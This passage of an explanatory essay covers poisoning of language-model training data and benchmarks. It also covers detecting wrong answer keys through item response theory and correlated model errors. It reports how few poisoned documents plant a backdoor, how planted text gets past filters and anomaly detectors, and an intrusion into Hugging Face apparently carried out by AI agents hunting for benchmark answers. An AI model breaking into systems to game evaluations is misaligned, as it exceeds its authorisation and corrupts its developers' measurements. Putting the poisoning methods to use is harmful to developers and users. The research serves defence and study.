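Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and the larger ones were generally trained on more text. The poison was meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances.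 Here, the behaviour was writing gibberish.

The researchers saw no successful backdoor with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough in models of every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the standard training data for the smallest models and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. If an attacker had needed to poison 0.1 per cent of the largest models' training data, they would have had to supply about 600 times as much text.

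Clean text probably fails to dilute a backdoor because the backdoor is triggered by circumstances that hardly ever occur in clean data, so few clean examples can correct it.

Ordinary tests miss a backdoor for much the same reason. They rarely reproduce the conditions that trigger it, and the model otherwise behaves normally. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on poisoned data, scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. Whether the backdoor worked again depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

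The result does not establish that 250 documents would compromise a finished product. The gibberish backdoor is simple, and even the largest model in the study was small compared with today's leading models. In another experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. The study did not test whether backdoors from the main training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into a safe assistant.

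Corrupting a small share of preference data may also be enough to manipulate a model. *SAFER* (2025) cites experiments in which 0.3 to 0.5 per cent was enough. An attacker can choose which records to change, so the errors need not be random. According to the paper, most studies of such attacks demonstrate the weakness, and few look systematically for ways to detect or correct it.

### How much planted text reaches a model?

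In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data. Text planted on the web would first have to get through the developers' filters, which discard most of the text collected. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text would get through. They simulated the process on copies of pages from a public web archive to avoid harming real websites.

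In their estimate, 3.4 per cent of pages had a place where outsiders might add text. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9 per cent of the additions, and 5.5 per cent of the resulting documents passed the filters. The chance that planted text would reach the training data was therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13 per cent. That is a small share, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 per cent of the documents in the training collection whose filters the researchers used. Other developers' filters could give a different result.

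The filters removed more than nine-tenths of the documents that contained planted text, but they select for quality and did not detect the planting. When the researchers left the original text in place, 7.2 per cent of the documents passed, which was not significantly different from the share that passed with planted text.

Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included planted text favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, then measured how often each model preferred that company. When the planted text made up 0.1 per cent of the training data, the preference rose by 19 to 21 percentage points. Instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to respond to requests, removed most of the effect, leaving a shift of 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 points in the largest. A developer would be unlikely to notice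 a shift of that size, since standard benchmarks rarely include questions about which aircraft maker is better.

Because planted text was a fixed share of the training data, the largest model here read about 20 times as much of it as the smallest, yet kept less of the effect. This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that size does not protect a model, because the experiments with 250 documents did not include this later stage of training. A backdoor may also be harder to remove than a general preference, because ordinary examples do not include the circumstances in which it appears.

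Benchmarks can also be poisoned. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained small models on poisoned data connected with benchmarks. In all 30 set-ups, the benchmark score rose while the model learned a hidden behaviour. Two existing filters, set to flag at most 5 per cent of clean examples, caught no more than 2.8 per cent of the poisoned ones.

### Errors chosen to look ordinary

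Those filters did worse than chance, since flagging 5 per cent of all examples at random would have caught about 5 per cent of the poisoned ones. They flagged unusual examples, but the poisoned ones looked more ordinary than the clean ones.

Accidental errors often contradict the data around them, as the wrong scores in UltraFeedback did. An adversary who knows how developers look for errors can try to avoid such contradictions.

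*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors, programs that look for text unlike the rest, on training examples contributed by the public. In most configurations, the detectors found none of the poisoned examples. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 is perfect, and missed most of them. The poisoned examples were relevant to the subject and contained no garbled or openly harmful text, so they resembled ordinary training data.

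Processing can still remove some kinds of poison. In a further test, Graf and colleagues had an AI model rewrite the training text, as some developers do to improve its quality. The rewriting removed planted text that looked unnatural, but about two-thirds of the claims written in natural language survived. Human experts could judge whether such claims are true, but they cannot read an entire training set. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* calls comprehensive screening by experts impractical and far too expensive.

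The knowledge graph has an advantage over these filters because it tests whether a claim agrees with medical knowledge, however ordinary the wording. An adversary can make a false claim sound plausible, but it will still conflict with a correct database. Checking answers this way helps less against a backdoor, because the model may answer correctly until the backdoor is triggered.

*ToxScreen* (2026) points out that an auditor inspecting a finished model for backdoors may have neither the training data nor a clean version of the model. A clean version would give the auditor something to compare the model with, just as an uncorrected GPS position does for someone testing a correction stream. But to produce one, the developer would have to retrain the model without the poisoned data, which requires knowing which data is poisoned.

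*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, finds that audits of finished models are expensive and may miss small distortions. It concludes that no single defence can reliably prevent poisoning.

### Laboratory demonstrations and known incidents

Public discussions of poisoning sometimes mix experiments with real events. Two of the four main cases Hershkovitz presents were research demonstrations, one concerning Wikipedia and the image dataset LAION, and the other data for predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

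The other two cases were real. In 2016 users of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, quickly changed its behaviour, and anyone who read its messages could see the change. The second is the Pravda network, a group of websites linked to Russia that has spread manipulated content to open sources, including some language editions of Wikipedia. The Pravda case is closer to the problem of a shared reference because many developers train on Wikipedia. The content may later enter training data or appear when an AI system looks something up, but its presence in a source does not prove that it has changed a particular model.

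In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models for many developers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, although the intruder gained access to some internal datasets. According to Fortune (2026), AI agents running on OpenAI's models carried out the intrusion while looking for benchmark answers.

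Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises Hugging Face's later findings. The agents had accessed five customer datasets. The company found no unauthorised change in the software it had released, and no sign that anything had written to a database from the machines it examined. Dubach notes that these findings have limits. For example, the absence of an unauthorised release does not prove that the agents lacked the access to make changes.

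There is no public evidence that the intrusion altered a hosted dataset. But reading a dataset can also do harm if it contains test answers, because those answers can inflate an AI system's score.

The small number of known incidents is only weak evidence that poisoning is rare, because a successful attack may go unnoticed. Engineers counted nine GPS faults in eighteen years by comparing the satellites' broadcasts with accurate orbit and clock data calculated afterwards. AI developers have no comparable record against which to check most of their training data.

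### Why one poisoned source may not affect every model

In the simple arithmetic of a shared error, every user receives the same error c. Poisoned data may affect models very differently, because developers differ in how they filter data, mix it with other sources and train their models.

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) gave poisoned benchmarks to three self-improving coding agents, which use their results on benchmark tasks to change their own instructions and tools. The researchers then tested whether later versions of the agents wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks. In some cases they did, but the agents differed greatly, and the result depended on the benchmark, the underlying model and the design of the system.

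One of the three, the Darwin Gödel Machine, did not pick up the insecure habit in early tests. The attack worked only after the researchers changed one of the system's internal instructions, and an attacker who controlled only the benchmark could not have made that change. The system's designers had instructed it to make general improvements and avoid changes that helped only with particular tasks. They meant to keep it from specialising, but the instruction also made the system harder to poison.

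However, Roesner and Kohno found that once an agent had picked up an insecure habit, further rounds on clean benchmarks did not always remove it, even when those benchmarks dealt with security. The developer may have to go back to a version from before the poisoned benchmark was used.

The form of the poisoned data can also matter. When Wu and colleagues poisoned preference data, the hidden behaviour appeared in at most 30 per cent of test cases, compared with at least 82 per cent when the models learned directly from poisoned answers.

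These differences could make it useful to compare models. In January 2016, NIST's clock comparisons revealed the GPS time error when only one of the two receivers had it. Similarly, if a poisoned source changes one model but not another, their answers on the affected subject should differ. Someone would have to ask both models about that subject and, for a backdoor, do so under the conditions that activate it. Even then, disagreement alone would not show which model was wrong.

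## Can the answers of many models expose a wrong answer key?

The answers of many models can often expose a wrong key, because each model answers before anyone compares its answer with the key, so a mistake in the key need not affect the answer. If weak models tend to choose the keyed answer and strong models choose another, the key is probably wrong. Researchers who ranked about 19,000 questions in this way concluded that nearly all of the 200 most suspicious keys were wrong. The method fails when models have learned the key's mistakes, and it sometimes flags a good trick question as an error.

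### Which users carry information about the reference

A model's score depends on the answer key, just as a rover's position depends on the base coordinates. But the model gives its answers before they are marked, so they do not contain the shared error c. In this respect, each answer resembles the outside measurement y in the earlier arithmetic. A list of every model's answer to every question may therefore reveal a lot about the key, even though the scores alone reveal little.

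The answers of many models can expose a wrong answer key only if the models did not learn from the same reference data. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled with the objects they show, is a case where they did. Developers train conventional image classifiers on one part of it and test them on another, and people labelled both parts in much the same way. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, confirmed wrong labels on 2,916 of the 50,000 test images. On wrongly labelled images, larger classifiers matched the original label more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected label less often. The larger classifiers had apparently learned the labellers' habits, including their errors, more thoroughly. Anyone who trusted them as the more capable classifiers would have become more confident in the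 wrong labels.

General-purpose AI models that accept both text and images learn from much broader data. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the ImageNet test images and found that about 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong. With the new labels, accuracy rose by up to 1.2 per cent for conventional classifiers and by 5 to 6 per cent for the general-purpose models. Some of the increase arises because the new labels accept any of several objects in a picture. But the difference between the two groups suggests that the general-purpose models were often right where the old labels were wrong.

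Even a conventional classifier does not inherit every mistake in its training labels, because random errors largely cancel out over many images. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels and found that some classifiers predicted them better than the original labels did. Recent classifiers also improved much less on earlier ones when scored against the new labels, so some of the apparent progress may have come from learning quirks of the original labels.

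### Why it matters which models disagree

Examiners looked for wrong keys this way long before anyone tested AI models. *Basic Item Analysis for Multiple-Choice Tests* (Kehoe, 1995) advises teachers to be suspicious of a question if more students choose one option the key marks wrong than any other answer, especially if those students tend to have high total scores.

The following invented example lists six models' answers to three questions from a long test. The models are ordered by their scores on the full test, and each question has four options, A to D.

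| Model | Score on the whole test | Question 1 (key: A) | Question 2 (key: C) | Question 3 (key: B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | A | D | B |
| 2 | 44% | C | A | C |
| 3 | 58% | A | B | B |
| 4 | 70% | A | D | D |
| 5 | 83% | A | C | D |
| 6 | 91% | A | C | D |

Five models match the key on question 1, but only two do on each of the others. Questions 2 and 3 are equally suspicious by number of matches, but different models match on each. On question 2, the two strongest models match the key, as we would expect if the question is hard and the key is correct. On question 3, only models 1 and 3 match it, and the three strongest models all choose D instead.

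Weak models often guess, and a guess is as likely to match a wrong key as a correct one. Strong models usually work out the answer, so their answers tend to match the key when it is correct and differ from it when it is wrong. All three strong models answered D to question 3, so they are right if the key should be D.

### A curve for each question

Item response theory turns this comparison into a calculation. It is a statistical model from human testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the test taker's ability and on the question. The version with four parameters per question is

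P = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

where

- P is the probability that a model's answer matches the key.
- θ is the model's ability (not a true value, as in the earlier arithmetic). The scale is arbitrary, so researchers can set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.
- b is the question's difficulty, the ability at which P is halfway between c and d.
- a is its discrimination, which determines how sharply P changes around that ability.
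- c is the value of P for a very weak model. Guessing among four options gives 0.25.
- d is the value of P for an arbitrarily strong model.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, added d to an existing formula to allow for able human test-takers who make careless mistakes. It improved the fit to only two of their four data sets and generally left the estimates of students' abilities unchanged. But d is useful for finding wrong keys, because it should be near 1 if the key is right and near 0 if the key is wrong.

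Suppose a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.25. If the key is right and d = 1, a weak model with θ = −2 matches it with probability 0.26, an average model with probability 0.63, and a strong model with θ = 2 with probability 0.99. If the key is wrong and d = 0, the same three models match it with probabilities of 0.25, 0.13 and less than 0.01. The weak model matches the key almost equally often in both cases, so nearly all the evidence comes from the stronger models.

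Stahl and Applegate (2013) tested this in *Early Detection of Item Miskey on a CAT* by simulating ten exams, each with 1,200 simulated test takers and eight wrong keys. A rule that combined the estimate of d with two other statistics caught 68 of the 80 wrong keys and raised no false alarms on the other questions. Seven of the 12 misses involved the same question, the hardest of the eight. Few people can answer a very hard question correctly, so their answers provide little evidence that its key is wrong.

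### Comparing two explanations

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found two problems with estimating d for every question and reviewing those with the lowest values. First, most estimates lie almost exactly at 1 and another group almost exactly at 0, so the questions within each group are hard to rank. Second, the fitting procedure can settle on a poor solution. For one question with a wrong key, it gave d = 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious.

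They therefore fit each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0, and each time choose the a, b and c that make the observed answers most probable. Then they compare the two probabilities.

We can do this by hand for question 3 in the table, where models 1 and 3 match the key and the other four don't. With d = 1, the curve can't fall as ability rises, so it fits best if it stays flat at 1/3, the overall share of matches. The probability of the observed pattern is then (1/3)² × (2/3)⁴ = 0.022. With d = 0, the curve can't rise, so it fits best if it stays at 2/3 for the three weakest models and drops to 0 for the three strongest. The probability is then (2/3)² × (1/3) = 0.148, so the pattern is nearly seven times as probable if the key is wrong.

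For question 2, the curve with d = 1 can jump from 0 to 1 between models 4 and 5, which gives the answers a probability of 1. The curve with d = 0 again gives only 0.022, so the answers are strong evidence that the key is correct.

Land and Bikel's score for a question is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability with d = 0 to the probability with d = 1, averaged over the models. It is 0.32 for question 3 and −0.64 for question 2, and any score above zero is suspicious. With six models, a factor of seven could easily be due to chance. If 114 models showed the same pattern and their answers were independent, the factor would exceed a thousand trillion. Real models often make the same mistakes, so the evidence is weaker, and Land and Bikel acknowledge that their 114 models amount to fewer independent ones.

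The method also has to avoid circularity, because researchers judge a model's ability by how often it matches the key, and wrong keys distort the ability estimates used to find them. Land and Bikel first estimate the abilities using only questions on which the better models tend to do better. They then hold those estimates fixed and fit every question separately, including those they had left out. This should work as long as most keys are right. If most were wrong, the best models would appear to be the worst, much as a receiver that relies on the majority of satellites can exclude the only good one.

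### What 114 models revealed

Land and Bikel collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Three benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning with ordinary multiple-choice questions. The other four contain preference data, so the answer key for each question is somebody's earlier judgement of which answer is better. The models date from 2023 to 2026 and range from very small models to leading commercial ones. Six are reward models.

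Land and Bikel left 137 questions out of the fit because the models' most common response was tied or invalid, and another 1,685 because every model other than the reward models gave the same answer. Of the remaining 19,164 questions, 874 had a score above zero.

To find out how many of the suspicious keys were wrong, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 classify each question as correctly keyed, wrongly keyed or subjective. The table below shows the share of wrong keys among the most suspicious questions, excluding the subjective ones.

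| How the questions were ranked | Wrong keys in the top 100 | Wrong keys in the top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fits with d = 0 and d = 1 | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| How many of the ten strongest models miss the key | 89.0% | 91.5% |
| How many of all the models miss the key | 80.0% | 73.5% |

A reviewer who checked the top 200 questions would find 190 wrong keys with Land and Bikel's method, 183 by looking only at the ten strongest models, and 147 by counting all the models equally. Most of the improvement therefore comes from giving more weight to strong models, and the curves add a little more.

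The method also misses many errors. GPT-5.4 classified 81 per cent of the 874 questions with a positive score, or about 710, as wrongly keyed or subjective. It classified 3 per cent of the rest, or some 550 questions, the same way. The method thus found somewhat more than half of the wrongly keyed or subjective questions.

Some of the errors are obvious. In one question, Marin and his neighbour Nancy each eat 4 apples a day, and the task is to find how many they eat in 30 days. The answer in the key is 150, but the correct answer is 240, which is not among the options. The error came from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems that other researchers had converted to multiple choice.

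Another wrong key passed from MMLU-Pro to JudgeBench. The original problem asks how far a hawk's prey travels as it falls along a curve, and the correct answer is 209.1 metres. MMLU-Pro turned the problem into a multiple-choice question with ten options and marked 198.7 metres as correct. JudgeBench, which tests how well models judge answers, copied this key, so it treats an answer of 198.7 metres as better than one of 202.7 metres, although both are wrong.

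In RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, many errors come from the way its creators built the questions. To test whether a model would prefer a long, polished answer with a mistake to a short, correct one, they shortened the good answers, which made some of them useless. One request asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The answer marked as better only restates the task in one sentence, while the other contains a working program. Nearly a third of the questions that Land and Bikel fitted in the hardest chat section had a positive score.

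### What experts found in nine benchmarks

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used a simpler statistical signal to find suspicious questions, then had people check them. If a benchmark measures a single ability, a model that gets one question right should be more likely to get any other question right. They therefore calculated how strongly the results on each question correlate with the results on all the others. A question with a low or negative average correlation is suspicious, since models that do well on the other questions don't do better on it.

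They applied this to nine benchmarks, using 40 to 91 models on each, and reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark. Two medical professionals checked the medical questions, a native speaker checked the Thai ones, and a psychologist who specialises in mathematics assessment checked the school mathematics ones. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 questions (84 per cent) had real flaws.

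Some answer keys were wrong. According to one, a parsimonious statistical model includes too many variables, when it should use as few as possible. In a Thai exam, the text-recognition software had apparently misread the Thai numeral seven as the similar-looking numeral three, so a question about the number of nouns in a passage no longer offered the correct answer.

Other questions had a correct key but faulty marking. In one GSM8K problem, Peter buys 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50 each, for a total of $7. The marking program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Nothing is wrong with the question or the key, so a reviewer also has to look at models' answers to find the fault.

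Such faults can change a ranking substantially. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 was third from the bottom before the benchmark was corrected and second from the top afterwards. Earlier reviewers had estimated that about 5 per cent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong keys. That would probably not move a model so far unless the scores were very close. Faulty marking may explain more of the change. When Truong and colleagues examined the first 100 questions, they considered about 30 invalid, nearly all because of the marking.

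Both studies needed many different models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations. When Land and Bikel reduced their panel from 114 models to 57, the share of wrong keys in the top 100 fell only from 98 to 97 per cent. It was 85 per cent with 15 models and 71 per cent with seven. A developer with only a few versions of its own model would do much worse.

### When every model gives the same answer

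If all the models choose the same answer, ranking them by ability no longer helps. Their agreement is a reason to suspect the key if their answer differs from it, but if their answer matches, the agreement doesn't show whether the key is right.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how well models reason about statistics, provides a small example of the first kind. It manually reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys in a high-school exam. Other questions in this group had correct keys but were very difficult, or depended on an image or on another question.

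Land and Bikel found 27 questions on which every model except the reward models rejected the key. They inspected each one and judged that 22 keys were wrong and the other five were matters of taste. Four of the 22 were variants of one problem, evaluating 1 + 2/(3 + 4/5). In all four, the solution labeled as better in the key begins by copying the expression incorrectly.

Unanimity among fewer models is weaker evidence. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) tested three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. On 134 questions, all the models that gave a readable answer chose the same option, which differed from the key. The researchers call these only candidates for correction, because models tend to make the same mistakes. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64 to 74 per cent of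 the time, compared with 26 to 27 per cent after the researchers shuffled the answers between questions.

The second possibility, that every model gives the same wrong answer as the key, is more serious because the question then looks exactly like an easy one that everybody gets right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) makes the same point about AI models that check one another, whose agreement cannot distinguish a correct answer from a shared mistake. On most of the 1,685 questions that Land and Bikel set aside as unanimous, all the models matched the key. If some of those keys are wrong, the models' choices cannot reveal it. Detecting such errors requires information from another source, as does detecting a fault in all the satellites at once.

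We should expect such cases occasionally, because models sometimes all fail together. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges all answered 51 questions wrongly, about 5 per cent of the total. A shared misconception undermines the check only if the key is also wrong. That can happen because the people who write keys may hold the same misconception, or may have used an AI model to help them.

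### A reward model that agreed with the wrong labels

A model that has learned the answer key is no longer useful for checking it. Land and Bikel found a probable example when they checked which models matched the suspicious labels in the preference benchmarks. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model that ranks highly on RewardBench 2, matched 78 per cent of these labels, compared with 38 per cent for the other reward models. On the ordinary multiple-choice questions, the reward models did not match wrong keys unusually often.

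A good judge of answers should often disagree with a wrong label, so such a high rate needs an explanation. One possible explanation is contamination. The model's developers trained it on 40 million pairs of answers from public preference datasets, and the benchmarks drew on some of the same kinds of sources, so the training data may have contained the labels or very similar ones. Another is over-optimisation, in which developers repeatedly choose training data or model versions that score well on a public benchmark and so adapt the model to the benchmark's errors too. The answers alone can't show which of these happened, and the developers have not released the training data for this version. The model may also happen to follow the same rule of thumb as the people who made the labels.

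If several strong models had learned a key in this way, the search for errors would fail. For example, if models 4, 5 and 6 in the invented table had learned the key to question 3, they would answer B. Five of the six models, including the three strongest, would then match the key, and the question would look just like question 1. One such model among 114 makes little difference, but the danger grows as developers train on more of the same public data.

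Until then, known wrong labels can be used to test for contamination. A model that reproduces them much more often than its peers has probably learned something from the benchmark. GPT-5.2 seems to have done so, because it supplied a parameter that its SWE-bench task had not mentioned. Land and Bikel recommend that developers who find such a pattern check whether the benchmark overlaps with their training data before they treat a high score as progress.

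### Why people still have to check

A key may be right even when strong models reject it for good reason. The experts who wrote the science questions in GPQA Diamond designed the wrong options to mislead people who don't know the subject well. Six of the 165 GPQA questions that Land and Bikel fitted had a positive score. Land and Bikel assumed that these six keys are correct because experts had written the questions and two other experts had answered each one correctly. If the keys are correct, weaker models guessed more or less at random, while stronger ones knew enough to fall for a plausible wrong option. A wrong key would produce the same pattern, so no analysis of the answers can distinguish the two cases.

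The 95 per cent figure also needs some caution, because GPT-5.4 supplied most of the classifications behind it. For each question, it received arguments from up to three strong models for the keyed answer and from up to three for the main alternative. The method looks for keys that differ from strong models' answers, so a check by GPT-5.4 is not fully independent. If the strong models make the same mistake, GPT-5.4 may make it too and classify a correct key as wrong. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, though removing it left the ranking almost unchanged.

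Land and Bikel reviewed the highest-scoring questions themselves, except those in GPQA. They found that GPT-5.4 detected many errors accurately, but sometimes accepted the answer key when the question was a matter of taste. The 84 per cent reported by Truong and colleagues is stronger evidence in one respect, because it is based on human judgement. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because the studies used different benchmarks and Truong and colleagues also counted ambiguous questions and faulty marking as flaws.

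Some questions have no answer that everyone would accept. In one Thai exam question, a doctor gets an emergency call at eight in the morning, just as the national anthem begins and everyone is supposed to stand still. According to the key, the doctor should run to the patient by a route where nobody will see. The native speaker who reviewed the question thought it morally better to take the quickest route, but explained that the key reflects the importance the examiners place on outward conformity. A statistical score can flag this question, but someone who knows the culture has to decide whether to change the key, rewrite the question or drop it.

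The work is at least manageable. Experts reviewed 450 of the more than 10,000 questions in the nine benchmarks that Truong and colleagues studied. An AI model can also make a first pass. When the researchers had OpenAI's o1 explain which of 100 GSM8K questions were invalid and why, 98 per cent of the faults it reported were real. Those questions are easy, though, and a strong model nearly always answers them correctly.

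Replacing the key with the models' answers would be risky on harder material. Volkov and colleagues describe a test on difficult ImageNet pictures where GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, disagreed with trained human annotators. When the annotators looked again, they accepted the model's label or added it to their own in about half the cases. In the rest, they had been right and the model was wrong.

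## How independent are the other sources an AI developer can turn to?

AI developers can often check a shared reference against other sources. Other AI models are the easiest to use, but several models amount to far fewer independent checks. In a study of forecasts, three models from different companies counted as only about 1.2 independent models. Human experts, computer-checked proofs and measured outcomes are more independent of the reference, but they are slower or cover fewer questions.

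Two sources are independent if neither is more likely to be wrong when the other is. Sources with different names and owners may not be independent. Models from rival companies may have learned the same false claim from the same web page, and two people who have never met may make the same mistake because the question makes it easy to make.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers studied this problem long before AI developers did. One way to make a critical system more reliable is to have several people write the same program separately, run all the versions and accept the result that most of them give. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in a 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

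Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, all from the same specification. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an approaching object. The researchers ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program, already tested on several million cases.

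The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average was about 700 failures in a million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. They failed together on 325 inputs, compared with about two expected if their failures were independent.

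About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong result in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer checked only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line.

The 28th program was itself a shared reference for the other 27. If it alone had been wrong on some input, all 27 would have appeared to fail at once, but no more than eight ever did. Knight and Leveson acknowledge that all 28 programs could have had the same fault, which their comparison would have missed.

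Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the experiment was a small class project with loose development methods and too little testing. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They added that UCLA had also used students and that they could find no evidence it had tested for independence. They also cited a NASA experiment in which John Kelly, one of the critics, had taken part. Its 20 programs from four universities also did not fail independently, as reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

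Voting did help, but much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. In their reply, Knight and Leveson put the average failure rate at 700 in a million for a single program and about 40 in a million for a vote among three. With independent failures, the rate for the vote would have been about one in a million. They concluded only that independence did not hold for the problem they studied, so engineers should not simply assume it when they calculate the reliability of a system on which lives depend.

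Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that different versions of a program fail independently at the very low failure rates required of the most critical systems. US regulators want such systems in airliners to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, or 114,000 years. Independence between versions is topical again because AI makes programs much cheaper to write. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started to experiment with many versions of the same program.

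### Counting independent sources

A formula from survey statistics shows how much correlated errors reduce the value of extra sources. Suppose that n sources each have an error with variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation ρ. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. The average of the n errors then has the variance

σ² (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

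The average of m independent errors would have the variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

and this m is the effective number of sources. It equals n when ρ is 0, and 1 when ρ is 1. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so ten or a thousand sources with a correlation of 0.5 can never count as more than two.

The formula assumes that all the errors have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation. If only the correlations differ, using their average gives the same result. The formula also leaves out any constant bias. Correlation measures how errors vary together from question to question, so ρ can be 0 even if every source has a constant bias of +5.

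In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured these correlations for forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Some models may have learned the outcomes in training, so Spiro also removed the questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. On the remaining 414, the average correlation was 0.78.

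The three models therefore count as

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.78) = 1.17

independent sources. A thousand such models would count as fewer than 1.3. For human forecasters, Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, at which three people count as 1.9 to 2.5. The models also shared a bias that the formula leaves out, since on average they overestimated the probability of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points.

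Some of this correlation reflects unpredictable outcomes rather than shared misconceptions. If two forecasters sensibly say 50 per cent for every toss of a coin, their errors are perfectly correlated because neither can know the outcome. But many of the models' errors were avoidable. The combined forecast of Metaculus users had a mean squared error of 0.084 on the full set of questions, about half that of the best model.

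### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Multiple-choice questions show shared mistakes more directly, because two models that are both wrong may still choose different answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using data from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

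Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, a model from Google and one from Writer, a smaller AI company, were both wrong on about 22 per cent of all questions, and they chose the same wrong answer in 99.87 per cent of those cases. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

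Wrong answer keys may explain some of the agreement, because both leaderboards take questions from MMLU or MMLU-Pro. When two models correctly answer a question whose key is wrong, they appear to share a mistake. Strong models make fewer real mistakes, so wrong keys account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes, which could make strong models look more alike than they are.

Shared mistakes limit how accurate a majority vote can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not identify which one.

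Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares groups of models selected for diversity with other groups of similar ability. When each group answered by majority vote, the diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, they gave 7.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 9.3 for the other groups. The largest reduction, 4.3 per 100, was on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, but there the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered and gave slightly fewer correct answers.

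### When AI models are the judges

Developers often have an AI model grade the answers of other models. To see how shared mistakes affect the grades, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. The judging models overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

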